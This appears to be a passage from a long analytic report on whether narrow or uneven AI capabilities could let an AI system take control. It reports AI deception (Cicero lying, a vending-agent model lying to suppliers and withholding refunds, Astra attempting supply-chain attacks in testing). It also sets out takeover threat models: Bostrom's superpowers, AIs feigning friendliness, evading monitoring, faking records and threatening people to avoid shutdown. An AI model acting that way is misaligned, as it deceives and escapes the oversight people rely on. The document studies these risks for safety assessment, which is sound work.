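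Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in general, though she doesn't consider it obvious. Competitive tasks matter most for gaining control, and in those a system only needs to be better than its opponents. It could win a negotiation even if nobody could negotiate much better than it did.

Chaos limits headroom in a different way. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. A forecaster who measures today's weather a thousand times more accurately can forecast only ten days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement would add ten more days. Instruments can't keep improving forever, so even an unlimited intellect couldn't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year.

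If human behaviour is partly chaotic too, a superintelligence could not plan a conspiracy years ahead by calculating what each person would do. This is a stronger argument against machines foreseeing everything than against machines gaining control, since people deal with chaotic systems all the time without predicting them in detail. A pinball player cannot calculate where the ball will be in a minute but keeps it in play by reacting to each bounce. An insurer makes money without knowing whose house will burn down. An AI that watched events and adjusted its actions would need only short forecasts, though it would lose control if its opponents could cut it off from information or act faster.

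### How long can AI systems keep working?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces the most widely used measure of how much an AI system can do unaided. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

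The growth has also sped up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an average doubling time of seven months since 2019, while METR's January figure for the period since 2024 is 89 days. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable because its test contains too few tasks of that length.

The horizon refers to a success rate of only 50%, and an attempt to gain control would have to be much more reliable. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that agents may have a roughly constant chance of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. The chance of success is then:

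chance of success = 0.5^(length of task / time horizon)

By this formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. It would finish a 160-hour project, about a month's work for one person, once in a thousand attempts. But if the horizon doubled four times, to 256 hours, the success rate on the same project would rise to 65%. At the pace METR measured in January, four doublings would take about a year.

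METR's tasks are mainly in programming, machine learning and computer security. A computer can usually score them, and nobody tries to stop the model. A coding agent can also try again after a failure, while a system caught trying to escape human control might not get another chance. Longer horizons on software tasks are therefore evidence that models are becoming more persistent, which they would need to be to gain control, but they are little evidence of how a system would cope with opponents.

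### Forecasts, shops and alliances

Forecasting is a better test of broad judgement, since the questions range from wars to share prices and no one knows the answers in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives the same questions to language models and to people, including superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

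In October 2025, the institute reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Extending the trend in a straight line, it expected models to catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The results did not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. Their view would be hard to defend if models caught up and then kept improving at the same rate. If chance sets the limit, as they expect, improvement should slow near the level of the best human teams.

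Running a shop tests several abilities together, and customers have a reason to look for weaknesses. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reports in *Project Vend* that the model found suppliers and took orders, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss, let staff talk it into discounts and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and the shop lost money. Newer models with better tools later made the shop mostly profitable.

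A similar machine then went to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, where reporters enjoyed tricking it. They persuaded it to cut its prices to zero and to buy a games console and a live fish. When the developers added a second AI as chief executive, a reporter forged documents to show that the board had suspended its powers. The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The system could do the accounts and order stock, but these skills did not protect it from people who lied.

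Models have done better with simulated customers. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year of running vending machines, partly by lying to suppliers and promising refunds it did not pay. The company estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. According to One Useful Thing, Claude Fable 5.2 estimated a 20–40% chance that the business it planned for Mollick would succeed. Mollick suspected that a few hours of human work each week would fill the gaps. He stopped the project because he feared it would take customers' money without giving them anything of quality in return.

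The board game Diplomacy comes closer to a struggle for power. Each of seven players controls a European country before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. Nobody can win without allies, and any ally may break a promise. In 2022 Meta entered an AI called Cicero in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. Its average score was more than double the human average, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

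Cicero combined a language model with a separate program that planned moves, and its success seems to come more from the planning. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play about two dozen further games with it for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They found that Cicero won through better tactics but was worse than people at deceiving and persuading. It did deceive at times, once explaining a late reply by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend, an example the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives.

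Cicero won despite being the weaker negotiator, so strength in one ability partly made up for weakness in another, even in a contest about alliances. The weakest-link model therefore underestimates jagged systems in this case. But Diplomacy has a fixed map and a short list of legal moves, and Cicero's games allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation, which favors a player that calculates quickly. The other players also could not refuse to deal with Cicero, change the rules or unplug it.

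### Breadth from several systems

The argument about breadth is less reassuring as systems become broader. GPT-5 had far fewer gaps than GPT-4 in the ten-domain test. In the example with five abilities, the harmonic mean passed the human level once the weak abilities rose to average. Anyone who relies on a system's weaknesses for safety has to check regularly that it still has them.

A single system might not need all the abilities itself. Developers already use teams in which a lead agent divides a job, such as a review of research, among other agents. Suppose the system that scores 10 at breaking into computers and 0.5 at everything else joins another that scores 0.5 at breaking into computers and 2 at everything else. Each is below the human level at something, but if each does what it does best, the team's lowest score is 2.

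Identical copies are less help because they share the same blind spots. A thousand copies of a slow writer will finish a large report sooner than one would, but a thousand copies of KataGo would all overlook the same ring of stones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way, and that one agent's mistake can spread to the others. Cooperation is also a separate ability, and a team that was bad at it would waste its other strengths.

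The total ability of AI systems still matters. Grace guesses that systems whose combined ability was slightly greater than von Neumann's could not take over the world, while systems with the ability of a million modern civilisations probably could. She adds that only the effort that went into gaining power would count. If nearly all AI systems did the accounting and programming that people asked for, the few that were scheming would face opponents with many other AI systems working for them.

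Other people can also supply the abilities that someone seeking control lacks. Cortés did not learn Nahuatl but relied on Malintzin to interpret. A system that was poor at dealing with people might need only one capable person to do it on its behalf, although its opponents could then try to win that person over.

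## Could one superhuman skill be enough?

A star footballer may be unable to cook, drive or understand a contract, but this does him little harm because he can pay a chef, a driver and a lawyer. An AI system that was superhuman at one thing and poor at the rest might make up for its weaknesses in the same way. Controlling people might still require many skills, but the system could start with one and use it to acquire the others before anybody challenged it.

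Whether one superhuman skill is enough depends on what its owner can get in exchange for it and what else the exchange requires. A superhuman footballer, for example, also needs a league that pays him, a bank that keeps his money safe and employees who don't rob him.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

In chapter 6 of his 2014 book, Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI seeking control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he counts a skill as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. A program that could outwit any single security expert would not have the hacking superpower if all the world's experts together could keep it out.

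The table gives the uses Bostrom had in mind, along with other things the AI would need.

| Superpower | What it could bring | What else the AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification (making AI systems, including itself, more intelligent) | Any mental skill it lacks | Computing power, data, and time for experiments |
| Strategizing | Distant goals, and ways to overcome opponents | Good information, and people or machines to carry out the plan |
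| Social manipulation | Supporters, and release from human control | Contact with the right people, and their lasting trust |
| Hacking | Computers, money, and escape from human control | Ways to spend the money and keep the computers once the owners notice |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance and space transport | Laboratories, materials, factories and testing |
| Economic productivity | Money, and whatever it buys | Customers, a bank account, and courts that protect its property |

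Money looks like the easiest of these gains to convert, because it buys almost anything. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader imagined a share-trading AI that collected trillions of dollars, which its owners could spend on research into more general AI. Another reader replied that the world would close its stock markets and make people sign for their shares on paper before it let one trader become so dominant.

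Both could be right, but about different amounts of money. A program that made $10 billion would look like a successful hedge fund and could fund a lot of AI research, while one that made $10 trillion would alarm governments. Governments can also freeze bank accounts, and owners can switch off hacked computers, so an AI would have to keep defending any money or computers it gained.

### Good's intelligence explosion

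Bostrom singles out intelligence amplification because it puts "all other intellectual abilities" within a system's "indirect reach". A system that was excellent at AI research but very bad at conversation could train a successor that talked well. A trading program could only pay human researchers to try, and they might fail.

In the takeover he describes, researchers build an AI that keeps getting better at improving itself, until it does most of that work. It may then develop all the superpowers it lacked, plan in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally act openly.

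The idea comes from I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good's machine already surpasses people at everything. Bostrom's version needs only the ability to design better AI, which it uses to gain its other skills. His version is therefore more relevant to a jagged system, but it also assumes that skill at improving AI is enough to produce every other skill.

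Good's "unquestionably" is also too strong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an intelligence explosion need not follow even if AI does all the research on AI. Improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. An engineer who becomes twice as good won't progress any faster if the next improvement is twice as hard.

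### Enough for a catastrophe

Some skills might do enormous damage on their own. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that people worry about superintelligence because it would include whatever abilities a takeover requires, and that an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were bad at everything else. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. In the longer work he is summarising, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he adds that they could emerge at any stage between narrow AI and superintelligence.

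Sotala also lowers the standard for success from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage to a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe. He defines such a catastrophe as one that could kill ten million people or more.

How much skill this takes depends on the world's defences. An AI that could design a dangerous virus would be a much smaller risk in a world that detected outbreaks within days and made vaccines within weeks. In some positions, no unusual skill is necessary. Sotala notes that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's weapons would need only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war.

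He also explains why an AI might attack before it was likely to win. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking control today and would have a 60% chance in a year, but a rival AI has a 90% chance of taking control before then. Waiting would give it only a 6% chance, so it does better to act now. Its attempt would probably fail, but could still kill millions of people.

Sotala uses the idea of crucial capabilities to answer critics who say that intelligence has too many dimensions for superintelligence to make sense. He replies that an AI only has to be superhuman in the dimensions that matter. This argument works well for catastrophe, which might require only one such dimension, but less well for lasting control, which may require most of the abilities a government needs.

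An AI might get some of those abilities from the people around it. In one of Sotala's scenarios, an AI officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, so no manager will risk their job by ignoring it. Its skill at strategy has given it authority over the company's staff, money and lawyers, although nobody decided to put it in charge.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI systems could overpower humanity if there were enough of them, even if they were not superhuman at anything.

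Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky uses a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate both amounts for the first AI able to do nearly everything a person can do from a computer. He concludes that the computing needed to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers.

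Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a more recent estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the computers used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million such copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, though he adds that the physical world may hold them back.

Karnofsky's argument requires broad ability but not superhuman ability. He assumes that each copy can do almost any job a person can do remotely, whereas three hundred million copies of Stockfish could only play chess. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies would work together against people. If half of them stayed loyal to their owners, people would have as many AIs on their side as against them.

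Karnofsky argues that the AIs could avoid being switched off by persuading or threatening people into renting servers for them, or by faking a company's records so that they seemed to be doing their normal work. They would have to do this before they had any security of their own, so they would need to be good at deception from the start, however many of them there were.

### Does AI research feed itself?

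The most important conversion to test is the one Good described. Companies already use AI to improve AI, so Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues tried to estimate whether this process could keep accelerating by itself.

They describe a loop in which a more capable AI contributes more to research, the research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces an even more capable AI. The training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has already fallen by a factor of 700 in seven years.

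The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

strength = return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency

If the strength is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating even when companies add no more human researchers or computing power. If it is below 1, progress slows without those additions.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the first number at about 1, because research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency has added about 0.065 points to the index. The second number therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point of capability would have to make research about 15% more productive.

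Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself if switching staff from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

No one has measured that gain directly, so they make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A rate of 15% per point would require a gain of more than ninefold.

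At 9%, the strength of the loop is 9% × 6.5, or about 0.59. If an outside improvement, such as a new supply of chips, raised capability by one point, the extra research would add another 0.59 points, then 0.34, then 0.20 and so on. The total would level off at about 2.4 points. AI would more than double the benefit of the new chips but could not keep progress accelerating without more of them.

Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

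But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions during AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

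Other parts of the work could still slow the loop. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. An AI that has ideas ten times faster will not make progress ten times faster if it has to wait for computers to test them. Some better algorithms also bring their full benefit only in larger training runs, which need more chips.

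AI may also improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Even if it makes that step free, the total cost falls only by half. Progress would look very fast for a while and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

Their distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters even more for whether an AI could convert one superpower into others. AI might improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can quickly check the result, such as programming, games, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. These skills alone could sustain the loop of self-improvement, even if the AI barely improved at managing people or judging a political crisis. Intelligence amplification would then make the AI a better programmer and mathematician without giving it Bostrom's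 other superpowers. However, a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

### Can AI talk its way to power?

Persuasion also seems easy to convert into power, since a persuasive system could talk people into giving it money, passwords or votes. The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 written conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026.

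In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some talked to an AI and others to a person, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far human partners moved participants' ratings compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

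| Human persuader | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top 10% or so of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their own earlier conversations. Their effect was then 9.7 points, still about four points smaller than the AI's.

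Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

Much of the lead seems to come from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut the checkable claims in an average conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

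In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

These results are impressive, but they are far from political power. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about policies, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

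The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid for their time, whereas a voter can close the window after one sentence. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little, and someone who does it might still refuse to hand over a password or to disobey an order. The persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the results do not show whether AI could out-argue a friend, priest or party leader they trusted.

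To gain power, a persuader would also have to turn opinions into votes or obedience, and then keep them while opponents argued back. Each conversation in the experiments had only one persuader. If two parties used equally good AI, a voter might hear brilliant cases both for and against a tax.

AI's main advantage might be the number of conversations it can hold. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 in their careers. A company running 10,000 copies of a model could hold that many in 15 minutes, if it found enough people willing to talk. It could also talk to the same people again every week, though nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

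An AI could also try to persuade only the few people who matter, such as the technician who controls its network connection or a minister deciding whether to shut it down. The average effect on thousands of strangers is weak evidence of whether this would work. A small chance of success per person could be enough if the AI had many people to try, but a minister can ask colleagues for advice and take longer than 14 minutes to decide.

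The power might also go to someone other than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if every party can use the best models, the companies that build them can decide which positions the models argue for. A company could therefore gain political influence from a system that has no aims of its own.

### What could stop the chain?

One obstacle, as Grace points out, is that an AI's opponents would have AI too. A reader of *The Problem*, an essay about AI takeover, argues in a comment that if AIs about as good as people at broad skills exist for several years before far superhuman ones, the later systems will face capable AI defenders. A bank could use AI to look for signs of theft, and a company could have one model check another's work.

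This is a good reason to doubt that a system would ever have one of Bostrom's superpowers, since it would have to surpass everyone else and their AI combined. But defences help only where people use them, and a hospital running ten-year-old software gets little protection from a security model it hasn't bought. Karnofsky adds that a balance between AIs would not protect people if the AIs on both sides cooperated with each other.

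Delays are another obstacle. Suppose a company's AI is eight months ahead of its rivals. If it takes three months to turn a skill into money and another 18 to turn the money into a data centre, the rivals will catch up before the building is finished. Local protest can lengthen the wait. Cunningham and colleagues report that opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

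But some exchanges are much faster. A person with money can rent computers within minutes, and a hacker can steal access to them. The most worrying chains therefore stay inside computers for as long as possible. Technology research is less worrying by this measure, because an AI that has designed a weapon still has to get somebody to build it.

The hardest objection to answer is that planning a series of conversions is itself a broad ability. To use its profits to gain control, a trading AI would have to realise that money can buy computers, find a seller, hire people it could trust, hide its purpose and notice when the plan was going wrong. These abilities go well beyond trading. The same objection applies to Bostrom's strategizing superpower, because a system that could out-plan the rest of civilisation would have to understand people, money and machines, and so could hardly count as narrow.

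A system does not need broad ability if somebody else does the planning. The owner of a trading program can spend its profits on lobbyists and data centres while the program only buys and sells. But the power then belongs to the owner, at least at first. People would have good reason to fear such an owner, but the narrow AI would not have taken control.

AI research is again the exception. Developers want to use a model that is good at AI research to build broader models, and they supply the chips, the data and the plan. The first model does not need a desire for power or an understanding of politics. It could be as narrow as a good programming tool and still help create a broader successor.

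### Which skills could convert?

AI research is the most plausible candidate for a single skill that would be enough, although on current estimates its acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. Hacking, persuasion and making money could bring resources quickly, but only a person or a system with broader abilities could turn those resources into lasting control. Technology research could bring the greatest physical power, but it depends more than the other skills on laboratories and factories.

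It is less clear whether superhuman skill at mathematics would be enough. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a trivial sum for a company that trains AI models. The skill would be worth far more if it carried over to AI research, as Wang expects it to. Computers can often check both proofs and algorithms, so the same training might make a model better at producing both. It is harder to check whether a model has chosen the right experiments to run, and a proof is not direct evidence that it can choose them well.

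Chess has almost nothing to exchange. Stockfish is free, so nobody has to pay or obey its owner to get the best moves.

Predicting protein structures is much more useful, but AlphaFold could not turn this skill into power by itself either. It cannot sell a prediction, hire a chemist or decide which disease to study. A predicted structure can help a drug company design a medicine, but the company still has to make the medicine, test it on patients for years and persuade a regulator to approve it. The company also receives the money from any sales, even if the medicine earns billions.

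## What threat can be inferred from a strong result in one field?

In March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had hoped to rule Japan, but the police arrested its leader within two months. Its chemists were skilled enough to carry out a massacre, but their skill did not help the cult withstand the police response.

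A result in one field can likewise be strong evidence of a threat and almost no evidence of a route to control.

### Thresholds for one field at a time

The companies building the leading models already assess danger field by field. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. In biology and cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route to such harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

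Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its reports on individual models, Anthropic calls the matching capability levels CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice | Whether it could beat the best defences |
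| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | Whether it would do so unasked, and whether it could hold on to anything it broke into |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use known weapons that could be catastrophic | How many people would try, and how many would succeed |
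| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace one of the few leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with effects comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse | Whether it could do anything without the team and its money |

None of these thresholds requires general superiority. A model could reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and still be very bad at law. A model can also meet a threshold in one field but not in another. For example, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and judges that it does not meet the threshold for automating AI research.

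The difference between threat and control is clearest in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law. Its top tier for hacking repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. Its top tier for loss of control describes a model that is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, works alone for long periods and evades monitoring. Examples include gathering resources while people actively try to stop it. A model can currently reach the top hacking tier with one skill, but it would need much broader ability to reach the top tier for loss of control. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, so they may change.

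Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgement. OpenAI says that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but that a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it. The company has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold only because it could not rule this out. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had reworded the threshold to match the danger more closely. The companies write these rules, test their own models and judge the results, so outsiders have good reason to want independent checks.

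Separate thresholds can also miss risks from combinations of capabilities. OpenAI notes that a model able to both hack and work alone for long periods might get around the monitoring the company relies on to manage every other risk.

### From a score to harm

A high test score does not hurt anybody by itself. Whether it points to real harm depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Does the skill hold outside the test? The model may have seen the answers in training, or the test may leave out the hardest part of the real task.
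2. Can the system act alone, or is there a willing user? A program that could never plan an attack may still supply the one skill that an attacker lacks.
3. Does it have access to what the attack needs? Hacking takes a network connection, and making a pathogen takes a laboratory.
4. Does it tend to act that way? Some models refuse harmful requests or stay within their instructions more reliably than others.
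5. How strong is the resistance? An attack that fails against a bank may shut down a small clinic.

| | Go engine | Protein structure predictor | Frontier model with strong hacking skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds outside the test? | Against normal play, yes | Largely, though chemists still check the predictions | On much real software, but less so on the best-protected |
| Alone or with a user? | A user can only cheat at Go | Only with a skilled user | Either |
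| Access? | The board | The user supplies the laboratory | Whatever people connect it to, or it breaks into |
| Tendency? | Only chooses moves | Only predicts shapes | Varies with the model and the situation |
| Resistance? | Hardly matters | The difficulty of making anything, legal controls, public health services | From almost none to very strong |

The Go engine is harmless because nobody can do anything terrible with a good Go move. Making the engine ten times stronger would not change this. OpenAI applies a similar rule and closely watches a field only if it can describe a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.

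The threat from a protein predictor depends almost entirely on the user, who has to do all the laboratory work. It should therefore be measured by how much the program adds to what that person could already do. OpenAI's rules also include this idea, since harm counts only if people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.

None of the five answers makes the hacking model harmless, so the danger it poses depends on evidence about each of them.

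### Novices in a laboratory

Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the model had been better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons in internal tests. But good advice does not give a novice the manual skill or sterile workspace needed for laboratory work.

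In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work, a study reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 could use only the internet. Without being taught the techniques, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus not known to cause disease.

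Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The models helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, though even this difference could have been due to chance. When people had to choose the right pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

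The models did well on written biology tests, so the trial is a warning against inferring real-world danger from such scores. It does not show that the models were harmless, because only nine people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

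A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because the participants didn't have to buy equipment, obtain dangerous materials or join the separate tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could also study at home and ask other people for help, which the participants couldn't do. The models are the biggest limitation. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the trial, and the other models were about as old or older. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do, and there does not seem to be a similar trial with models from 2026.

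Even a small effect could matter if enough people tried. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempted something catastrophic and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. On average, there would be one catastrophe every ten years. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, there would be one about every seven years. If it also encouraged twice as many people to try, there would be one about every three and a half years. The trial could not measure whether AI would encourage more people to try, although people with AI were more likely to start the tasks.

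The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns these experts. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, Anthropic used human-run and automated tests on the later Mythos 5.1 and concluded that the model could not replace the specialists a weapons team would need.

### Simulated networks and real software

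A hacking model works on computers, so a test can come closer to the real task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures how far models can get through them without help. One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to attack. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10.

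These networks were small and undefended, with no security staff to notice the attack. The model started with access to them and was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. CyberScoop quotes AISI's more cautious conclusion that the model is "at least capable" of taking over small, weakly defended company networks. That is still a serious threat, because many clinics, schools and small firms have networks like that.

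On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI made a new test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a real, well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

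*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside security laboratory that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of the laboratory's 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Astra's scores within a single field therefore ranged from 100% to zero, depending on how hard the problems were.

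OpenAI claims that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". This describes what the model could do before safeguards, and does not mean that every customer can use it that way. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections and then judged them sufficient for release. It is now rewriting the rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

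Limiting access to one model only delays the spread of its abilities. In 2025, models that anyone can download were six to ten months behind the best models in AISI's cyber tests, and AISI later found a smaller gap. AISI does not know whether downloadable models will also catch up with the recent jumps in ability.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

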